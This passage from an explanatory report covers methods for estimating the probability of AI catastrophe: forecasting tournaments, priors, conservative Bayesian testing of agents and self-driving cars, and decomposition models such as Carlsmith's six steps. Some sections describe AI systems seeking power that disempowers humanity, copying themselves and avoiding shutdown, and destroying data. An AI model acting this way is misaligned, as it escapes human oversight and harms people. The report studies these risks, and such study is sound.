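A quiet history may also be misleading because no one survives an extinction to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010. If 100 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out its inhabitants nine times out of ten, on average 50 planets would escape it and five more would go through it and keep their inhabitants. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have the catastrophe in their past, so inhabitants who compared historical records would badly underestimate the danger.

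*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) rejects the claim that this selection biases estimates based on the historical record. The answer depends on whether observers should treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with a clean record wonder whether the chance of the catastrophe was 50% or 5%. If they take their existence for granted, a clean record has a probability of 91% under the higher figure and 99.5% under the lower. The likelihood ratio is only 1.09, so the record gives them very little evidence about which figure is right.

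But the inhabitants were less likely to exist under the higher figure (55%) than under the lower one (95.5%), which gives a further ratio of 1.74 in favour of the lower figure. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.9, the same ratio an outside observer would get from watching the planet escape. On this accounting, no correction for the shadow is needed. Defenders of the shadow can object that the inhabitants could not have observed anything else. But an example from the philosopher John Leslie makes it hard to dismiss survival as evidence on those grounds. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed her own death either, yet she has good reason to suspect that the squad meant to miss.

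The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids or supervolcanoes, whose records go back millions of years, because a few years of AI without extinction are weak evidence whichever side is right. Selection also has little effect on the record of smaller disasters, because there would still be people to record an AI accident that killed 50 people, or even a billion.

### How far apart forecasters are

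In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute measured much of this disagreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-range questions, and 89 experts. They worked from June to October, first alone and then in teams that exchanged written arguments. The domain experts for AI are the roughly 30 participants who specialized in it. The institute and its co-author Hadshar report these median estimates for AI.

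| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but for extinction by 2100 it is only eight times theirs. So part of the disagreement, but not all of it, is about when AI would become dangerous. When a later survey asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. That assumption removed some of the uncertainty about timing, but the experts' median was still six times the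 superforecasters', down from about nine.

The tournament's organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on questions about distant dates they rewarded forecasters for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. This difference is suggestive, but the top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another better, perhaps because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

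In April and May 2023 the institute brought together people who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and searching for the sources of their disagreement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

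The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap of about 20 points, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. However, one reader of the study noticed that the skeptics' summary omitted the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

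The two groups' headline numbers differed, but their forecasts on some other questions were close. Both thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

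The groups also began from different comparisons, much like the rival reference classes in Freitas-Groff's exercise. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of advanced AI as a new dominant species. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did. One reader thought this natural, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it would happen. Another replied that such arguments usually turn out wrong, and that their failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts heavily against them.

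### The search for questions that would settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics who were not persuaded by theory said a real demonstration would raise their estimates, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. For the median pair of participants, one of the leading questions was expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between their estimates by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

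That is less than either Ruth or Omar expected from their invented precursor, and it partly supports the case for evidential screening. Participants could think of few observations before 2030 that would matter much to both sides. However, the study measured how they expected to update, and they may react differently to actual events. Its organizers also point out that a very informative question is hard to find among people who disagree this much, because if one existed, they would probably disagree less already. The two groups' most informative questions mostly differed. The concerned group's were about whether researchers can align AI with human intentions, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power.

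McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better questions more systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. Events named later in an interview could depend on earlier ones, which gives the method its tree shape. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not happen.

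The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. A question about a shocking event scores low if she thinks the event is almost impossible. They expressed the scores as percentages of the maximum possible value. The best question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 with an ineffectual response. A question about AI systems taking away many people's rights or access to services by 2030 scored 3.6%. The best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms scored 0.28%.

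Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This result favours the method, but it rests on eight people's quick judgements about very small probabilities. It also suggests that popular forecasting questions, many of which track AI's capabilities, provide little information about extinction. Even the best question scored only 6.3%, which leaves most of the uncertainty in place, and an answer that depends on large-scale deaths would come too late to prevent them.

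### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such numbers. When they reissued their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in October 2026, they wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They object only to forecasts of existential risk from AI. The new preface says that quantitative forecasts are generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

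Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a skeptic that a probability is right. One is induction from a reference class, but they argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is deduction from a reliable model. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out what the thief is looking for and where it might be. An asteroid's path can be modelled nearly as well, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, and they warn that people give a guess more authority when it is stated as a number.

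Their political argument, which doesn't depend on the statistics, is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, they say restrictions on openly released AI models would burden the companies and users who benefit from them in order to guard against a speculative danger.

The strongest reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. Leaving AI alone is also a policy, and it makes sense only if the danger is small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this kind of judgement themselves when they observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* adds that people can state their expectations more clearly with numbers than with vague words, and that numbers make it possible to track who forecasts AI progress accurately.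 Such tracking is useful for questions that resolve in a few years, but hardly for extinction.

Some decisions also don't require an accurate probability. Beard notes that setting priorities may require only knowing which of two catastrophes is more likely. The tournament provides some evidence for this. Superforecasters and experts differed eightfold in their estimates of extinction risk, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes.

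The reply is weaker for burdensome restrictions. A policy that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100 would save an expected 24 million of eight billion lives using the experts' median, and 3 million using the superforecasters'. Both numbers seem to justify a large sacrifice, but the assumed reduction of a tenth is no better supported by evidence than the medians are. The same calculation would favour spending heavily on any imagined threat that someone gave a probability of a few tenths of a percent. Such weak grounds can reasonably be enough for research funding, which takes little from anyone, but a ban on open models would take a good deal from particular people. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that those people don't have to accept a median of forecasts as an explanation.

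## Working with a range of priors

When several priors are consistent with the evidence, an analyst can calculate the result under each and work with the range of results. The simplest method is to repeat the calculation with a few priors. More formal methods cover every prior that fits a stated belief.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis recomputes an estimate under other reasonable assumptions to see how much it changes. Suppose a developer will release a coding agent if its estimated failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The table shows the estimate after two possible tests, using four priors from earlier sections. The last two priors come from the older agent that destroyed data in 10 of 1,000 tasks.

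| Prior | No failures in 1,000 tasks | 50 failures in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.0998% | 5.1% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| Old agent's record at a tenth of its weight, Beta(1, 99) | 0.09% | 4.6% |
| Old agent's record at full weight, Beta(10, 990) | 0.50% | 3.0% |

After 50 failures, the developer should refuse release under all four priors. After a clean test, release is acceptable under three of them but not under the prior based on the old agent's full record. An analyst who tried only the uniform and Jeffreys priors would have missed that disagreement. A range is better if it includes priors that informed people on each side of the decision would defend and leaves out those that nobody would defend.

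The analyst should report the estimate for every prior, along with the point at which the decision changes. In this example, with b fixed at 1, the decision changes when a rises just above 1. The developer can then ask whether what it knows about such agents justifies assuming more than one virtual failure, which is easier to discuss than the shape of the prior distribution.

The formula for the posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), also makes it easy to check whether the estimate depends mainly on the data or the prior. The prior's share of the numerator is a/(a + k). This share is 100% after a test with no failures. After 50 failures, it is 2% for the uniform prior and 17% for Beta(10, 990). In a model without such a formula, the analyst can double the prior's expected failure rate and recompute. If the estimate nearly doubles too, it comes mostly from the prior.

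Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, compared priors in this way for self-driving cars. They asked how many miles a car must drive to support a given limit on its rate of fatal accidents with 95% confidence. The uniform prior requires 56% more miles than the Jeffreys prior if there have been no deaths, 21% more after one death, and only 1% more after 43.

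### Sets of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the handful of priors with a whole set, such as every prior that gives a 90% probability to failure rates below 1 in 10,000. Updating each prior in the set produces a range of posteriors. The lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest across these posteriors are called its lower and upper posterior values.

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the chance of failure on the next task ranges from 0 to about 0.014%, depending on which prior in the set is used. A developer with a threshold of 0.1% can therefore release the agent without choosing among the priors.

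If one of the 1,000 tasks fails, the range becomes 0 to 100%. A prior gives a result near 100% if it puts 90% of its probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and 10% on a rate just below one. The failure rules out zero, so all the probability moves to the rate near one, even though 999 successes were extremely unlikely at that rate. A prior gives a result near 0 if it puts 90% on a rate just above zero and 10% on exactly one, which the successes rule out. Both priors fit the stated belief, and the range stays at 0 to 100% however many further tasks succeed.

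Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove the pessimistic half of this result. They answer the objection that it is too cautious by noting that the assessor has given no reason to reject the extreme prior. She can narrow the range only by specifying more about her prior, for instance by also giving a probability that the rate is below one in a million, which keeps some of her belief away from a rate of zero. As she adds detail, the range shrinks towards a single posterior.

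Even with such additions, a cautious analysis requires much more testing. In one example from Salako and Muhammad, software must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough. They then keep only that prior's probabilities for failure rates below one in a million, above one in 10,000, and between those two rates. The worst prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 tasks without a failure. If one task fails, the totals rise to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst one.

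### The worst prior that fits a belief

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the unfavourable end of the range of priors. It grew out of an informal argument in the licensing of safety software, in which an expert who is highly confident of a strict claim treats a looser claim as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this is justified and found that it almost never is without test results. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe upper limit on the chance of failure, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

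Test results help a good deal. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an agent's failure rate θ is below 1 in 10,000 and will say nothing more about it. After n clean tasks, a prior gives a chance of failure above some value m exactly when its average of

(θ − m) × (1 − θ)^n

is positive. To make this average as large as possible, move each part of the belief to the rate where the expression is highest:

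- The 90% has to stay at or below 1 in 10,000. The expression rises throughout that range, so all of the 90% goes to 1 in 10,000.
- The other 10% has to stay above 1 in 10,000. There the expression has one peak, at z = (1 + nm)/(n + 1), so all of the 10% goes to z.

The worst prior therefore has only two points. Its second point is a little above 1/n, because a much higher rate would probably have produced a failure during the test and a much lower one would do less harm. The highest possible m is the value that makes the average exactly zero:

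0.9 × (0.0001 − m) × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × (z − m) × (1 − z)^n = 0

For n = 1,000, the solution is m = 0.000139, or about 1 in 7,200. The table gives the solution for other records.

| Clean tasks | Rate that receives the 10% | Highest chance of failure on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 1 in 96 | 0.049% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 880 | 0.0139% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.0104% |

Most of the drop in the limit comes from the first hundred clean tasks. No record can bring the limit below 0.01%, because the worst prior puts all of the 90% at exactly that rate. Bishop and colleagues found this too pessimistic for an expert who has watched a very long clean record. They therefore let her also state a probability that the system has no faults. If she assigns 50 of her 90 percentage points to a failure rate of zero, the limit after 1,000 clean tasks falls to 0.0081%. They think experts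 can argue for such a belief more easily when the software is simple and parts of it have been formally verified. The belief would be hard to defend for a large language model.

The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose the assessor has seen 1,000 clean tasks and wants to know how confident she can be that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. The prior in the table would give 96%. But a prior that puts the 10% just above 1 in 5,000 fits her belief equally well and gives only 91%. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior from another question always makes the answer too optimistic.

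### Self-driving cars

The best-developed use of the method is for autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND study calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues start from an assessor's confidence, before any test driving, that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, based for example on a simple backup system that engineers can verify. Under the worst prior, she needs only 69 million miles if she starts out 90% confident, but 476 million if she starts out 10% confident.

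A conservative method can therefore require less testing than a standard one. The reduction comes entirely from the 90% prior probability. The method protects against unstated assumptions about the rest of the prior, but it still depends on the 90% being justified.

After a death, the result also depends on the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles. The worst prior puts the 90% probability at that rate, which makes a death extremely unlikely. Under this prior, the car needs 3.9 billion miles of driving to support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Raising the lowest rate a thousandfold would cut the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, but no road test could show which lowest rate is right.

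Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that moves its cars to a second city after 69 million miles without a death in the first. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, she needs no miles from it. If she is 99% sure, she needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. Past a certain point, more miles without a death in the first city increase the number needed in the second, because they make it more probable that the first city was unusually safe. An AI developer faces the same problem when it moves an agent from test tasks to real customers, or replaces one version of a model with another.

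An assessor who tries to use poor records conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor can be misled this way when the log records a failure but not which kind it was.

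### Averaging over priors

Averaging turns the range back into one number. The two earlier estimates, 10% and 0.001%, have an arithmetic mean of 5% and a geometric mean of 0.1%. Suppose they come from two models of the chance of a catastrophe.

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the models is right but can't tell which. It is also the right number for calculating expected loss. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the high estimate contributes 0.5 × 10% × 8 billion, or 400 million expected deaths, and the low estimate of 0.001% contributes 40,000. Halving the high estimate would therefore roughly halve the total, but it would barely change if the low estimate were zero.

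The geometric mean is the midpoint of the two estimates in orders of magnitude. It is a reasonable summary of the opinions of two people who have read the same evidence, but using it as the chance of the event strongly favors the low estimate, because a weighted arithmetic mean equals 0.1% only if the high estimate gets a weight of about 1%.

New evidence affects the two means differently. Suppose an event occurs that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The two estimates rise to 53% and 0.01%, and their simple average is 26%. But the event was more probable under the first model, so that model's weight should rise to about 66%, which makes the correct average 34%. The geometric mean of the odds needs no reweighting and comes to about 1% whether the analyst averages before or after updating.

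The strongest objection to the arithmetic mean is that it seems to produce a high risk estimate from ignorance alone. Someone with no idea how large a risk is might give equal probability to each factor of ten between one in 10^20 and certainty. Her median is then one in ten billion, but her mean is about 2.2%, and nine-tenths of that comes from risks above 10%. The calculation is correct, but the prior is at fault because it gives those risks a 5% probability, which someone who knows nothing about the subject has no grounds for. Before acting on a mean that depends on the top of a range, a decision-maker should ask what evidence supports that part of the range.

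### Confidence triplets

Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes asking experts for a confidence triplet [C, N, I] instead of a single number. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to one. C is also called the Belief in a catastrophe, and 1 − N is its Plausibility, which covers everything the evidence has not excluded. For the die with three unseen sides, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

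Lohn calculates an ordinary probability as C/(C + N), so very different triplets can give the same one. A probability of 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], the view of an expert who thinks she knows all she needs to. It could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the view of an expert who has almost no evidence, with a Plausibility of 99.7%. Nobody asked the skeptical and concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project for triplets, but the two groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. For example, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give the skeptics' probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give the concerned group's 25%. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

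Combining triplets is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, they contradict each other in 29% of the combined cases. Yager's rule assigns that conflict to ignorance, which leaves a Belief of 3%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 4.2%. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true of people who debate the same papers on AI.

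Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. His two additional questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, are still worth asking, because a single probability doesn't show the answers. But a government can't decide what to do from a triplet alone. To calculate an expected loss from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], someone has to decide how much of the 0.996 to count as danger, which again means choosing a prior.

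### Acting when the range straddles a threshold

If every prior in the range puts the risk on the same side of a decision-maker's threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. But if a regulator accepts a risk of up to 1% and the estimates are 10% and 0.001%, the decision depends on which estimate the regulator uses.

She could refuse unless even the highest estimate is acceptable. Salako and Muhammad describe conservative inference as a rule of this kind, known as Γ-maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. It suits decisions where a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal. But the most alarming prior that anyone adds to the set determines the answer. If she only compares the estimated risk with the threshold, she also ignores the downsides of refusing.

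Alternatively, she can calculate how much weight the high estimate needs before the average crosses the threshold. With a threshold t, a low estimate L and a high estimate H, that weight is

(t − L) / (H − L)

which is about 10% here. The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, so with the same threshold, the experts' figure would need a weight of 24%. A regulator who can't say exactly how much she trusts the experts may still be sure that it is more than that, or less.

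Changing the system can sometimes move the threshold. In the early 1990s, the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was supposed to fail in at most 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down and deserved more credit. Regulators licensed the plant on that basis, and later testing supported the looser figure with high confidence.

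Another option is to approve limited use first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that test flights can't show that an aircraft type will be safe over its whole lifetime, which may be 100 million flights or more. But they can support confidence in a small fleet's first six months, and a clean record in those months then supports confidence in the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this approach for autonomous vehicles.

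After a coding agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, a uniform prior gives a 50% chance of a failure in the next 1,001 tasks, but only a 10% chance in the next 111. Approving tasks in small batches doesn't make a failure less likely overall, but it lets the developer stop after the first failure, before many more users lose data. It offers no protection when the first failure would be the catastrophe, so approving such a step still depends on how much weight the decision-maker gives to the high estimate.

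## Estimating a catastrophe through the steps that lead to it

When a catastrophe has no historical record, an analyst can use decomposition, which means estimating the probability of each event that would have to come first and combining the results. Some of these steps may have records, or at least experts who know them well. The combined estimate still depends on listing the right steps and accounting for how they affect one another.

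### Chains and trees

If a catastrophe requires events A, B and C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula is exact, but its second and third probabilities must apply to worlds where the earlier events have already happened, and those worlds can differ a lot from today's.

A tree extends the chain to catastrophes with several possible causes. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its causes, while an event tree starts from an early failure and follows its possible consequences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both to a 1975 US government study of nuclear reactors. If every cause is necessary, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several independent causes is enough, she calculates the chance that none of them occurs and subtracts it from one. Suppose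 a hacker has a 30% chance of entering a network through a phishing email and an independent 20% chance of entering through a software flaw. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If a hacker who gets in has a 50% chance of stealing data, the overall chance of a theft is 22%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind for AI in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy. The report concerns highly capable systems that make plans, carry them out and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming that all earlier steps had happened.

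| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
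| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Changing the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the result, and few people could say with confidence which of the two sets is better.

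The list makes it easier to see what people disagree about. A reader who now considers the first two steps certain but accepts the other four numbers gets 9.9%. Another who thinks safe systems will be almost as easy to build as dangerous ones can change only the third number. However, none of the six steps has a record for calculating a frequency. Carlsmith replaced one subjective probability with six, which improves the estimate only if people judge the parts better than the whole. Experiments have tested this with mixed results.

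### Distributions instead of single numbers

Carlsmith's calculation uses one number for each step. In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Froolow replaced each number with a distribution of answers from a survey of the effective altruism community. His simulation repeatedly drew one answer for each step and multiplied them. Most simulated worlds had a low risk, but a minority had a very high one. His main estimate of the risk was about 1.6%.

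If the steps are independent, replacing each step's average probability with a distribution changes the median and spread of the estimated risk but not its mean. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. There are then four equally likely cases, with joint probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Their median is 0.09, but their mean is 0.25, the same as the product of the two average probabilities of 0.5.

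Froolow's 1.6% is a geometric mean calculated from odds. In the two-step example, that method gives about 12.5%, half the actual chance of the catastrophe. His simulation also produces a few very dangerous worlds and many fairly safe ones. This result is more useful than the 1.6% because it suggests that finding out which kind of world we live in would be very valuable.

### How errors combine

Many risk models multiply quantities as well as probabilities. For example, yearly losses from a type of cyberattack are

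attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors in the factors are independent, their variances on the log scale add up:

total variance = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²

where each s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of one factor. Suppose each factor is uncertain by a multiple of three in either direction. Four equal variances double the standard deviation, so the product is uncertain by a multiple of 3², or nine. This is much better than the worst case of 3⁴, or 81, because some errors will be too high and others too low.

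The partial cancellation disappears if the errors share a cause. With n factors of equal uncertainty s and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance is

n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Someone who is optimistic about cyber defence may underestimate the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do, so the errors in these estimates can be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between errors raises the uncertainty of the product from a factor of nine to a factor of about 32.

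The formula also shows where better data would help most. If one factor is uncertain by a multiple of ten and three others by a multiple of two, the product is uncertain by a multiple of about 13. Measuring the other three perfectly would only reduce this to ten. Halving the error in the least certain factor, on a log scale, would reduce it to about five.

### Steps with a common cause

Dependence between steps changes the estimate itself and not only its uncertainty. In the two-step example, suppose that one hidden condition, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, determines both probabilities. Both are then 0.9 or both are 0.1, with equal chance. The joint probability is

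(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41

compared with 0.25 when the steps are unrelated. Each step still has an average probability of 0.5, so an analyst who looked at the steps one at a time would notice nothing wrong.

Conditioning the second step on the first gives the right answer. Once the first step has happened, there is a 90% chance that control is hard, so the probability of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Multiplying this by 0.5, the probability of the first step, gives 0.41 again. An analyst who writes 0.5 for the second step has estimated its probability as things stand today, rather than its probability once the first step has occurred.

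The error grows with the number of steps. If six steps are equally likely to all have probability 0.9 or all have probability 0.1, the true joint probability is about 27%. Multiplying the six averages of 0.5 gives 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of 17.

A Bayesian network is a diagram that records such connections. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. In this example, the difficulty of control would be a parent node with arrows to both steps. Observing that one step has occurred raises the probability that control is hard, which in turn raises the probability of the other step.

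Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, write that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent. They consider this rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Estimating all those correlations can add more uncertainty than it removes, which they see as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

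### Routes missing from the tree

A fault tree gives no probability to causes its builder forgot. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such gaps. They asked students how often each branch of a fault tree explains why a car won't start. One group saw six named types of fault and a branch for all other problems, and assigned 7.8% of failures to that last branch. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

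If the second group had noticed the missing faults, they would have attributed 46.8% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. With three different types removed, the corresponding numbers were 61.1% and 22.7%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing. Adding a catch-all branch is therefore not enough, because people tend to underestimate what belongs in it.

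Risk modellers can account for routes to disaster that their model omits by adding a leak term, the probability that the disaster happens by one of those routes. Suppose a tree contains two independent routes with probabilities of 2% and 1%, for a total of about 3%. A leak of another 3% would nearly double the total to 5.9%. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set the leak to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every route. Their examples of attackers, targets and methods of cyberattack allow 560 combinations, from which they choose a small set, mostly of historically common types. They think entirely new combinations, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars with AI worms, will make up little of the risk over the next 12 months, an assumption that is harder to defend for longer periods.

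Workshop participants concluded that many such models may give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can show that the risk is already too high, but not that a system is safe enough. The bound is also reliable only if the estimates for the included routes aren't too high.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting an event into many stages, assigning a moderate probability to each and multiplying them can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. The forecast gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore about a 2% chance of the nomination, which he won.

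Three errors make such an estimate too low. People don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier stages occurred. For example, a political candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. People also hesitate to write 95% or 99%, even for stages that are nearly certain. Finally, they leave out ways of reaching the outcome without passing through every stage.

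One surprising win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since events that unlikely sometimes happen. If a plan really does need six independent pieces of luck, each with a 50% chance, it will usually fail, and multiplying the probabilities is correct. Anyone who accuses Carlsmith of the fallacy still has to say which of his six probabilities is too low and why.

A useful check is to split the opposite outcome into steps as well. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Someone who splits survival into six stages and gives each a 50% chance gets a 1.6% chance of survival. If she does the same for catastrophe, she gets 1.6% again, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. If her estimates depend this much on which outcome she splits up, they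 mostly reflect how the question was posed.

Splitting an event into routes can have the opposite effect. An analyst who lists twenty independent ways for AI to cause a disaster and is unwilling to give any of them less than 1% ends up with a total of at least 18%.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed AI risk models of this kind concern cybercrime, where there is some data on the steps. Murray and colleagues follow six stages:

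1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, steps to success and damage.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers without useful AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, usually benchmark tasks.
5. Ask experts how the factors would change if an AI could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For step 5, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss and revise their answers. Each run of the simulation takes all its factors from the same expert, which preserves the links between that expert's estimates, such as those that come from believing AI helps attackers at every step. Froolow's independent draws could combine one person's optimism about a step with another's pessimism about the next.

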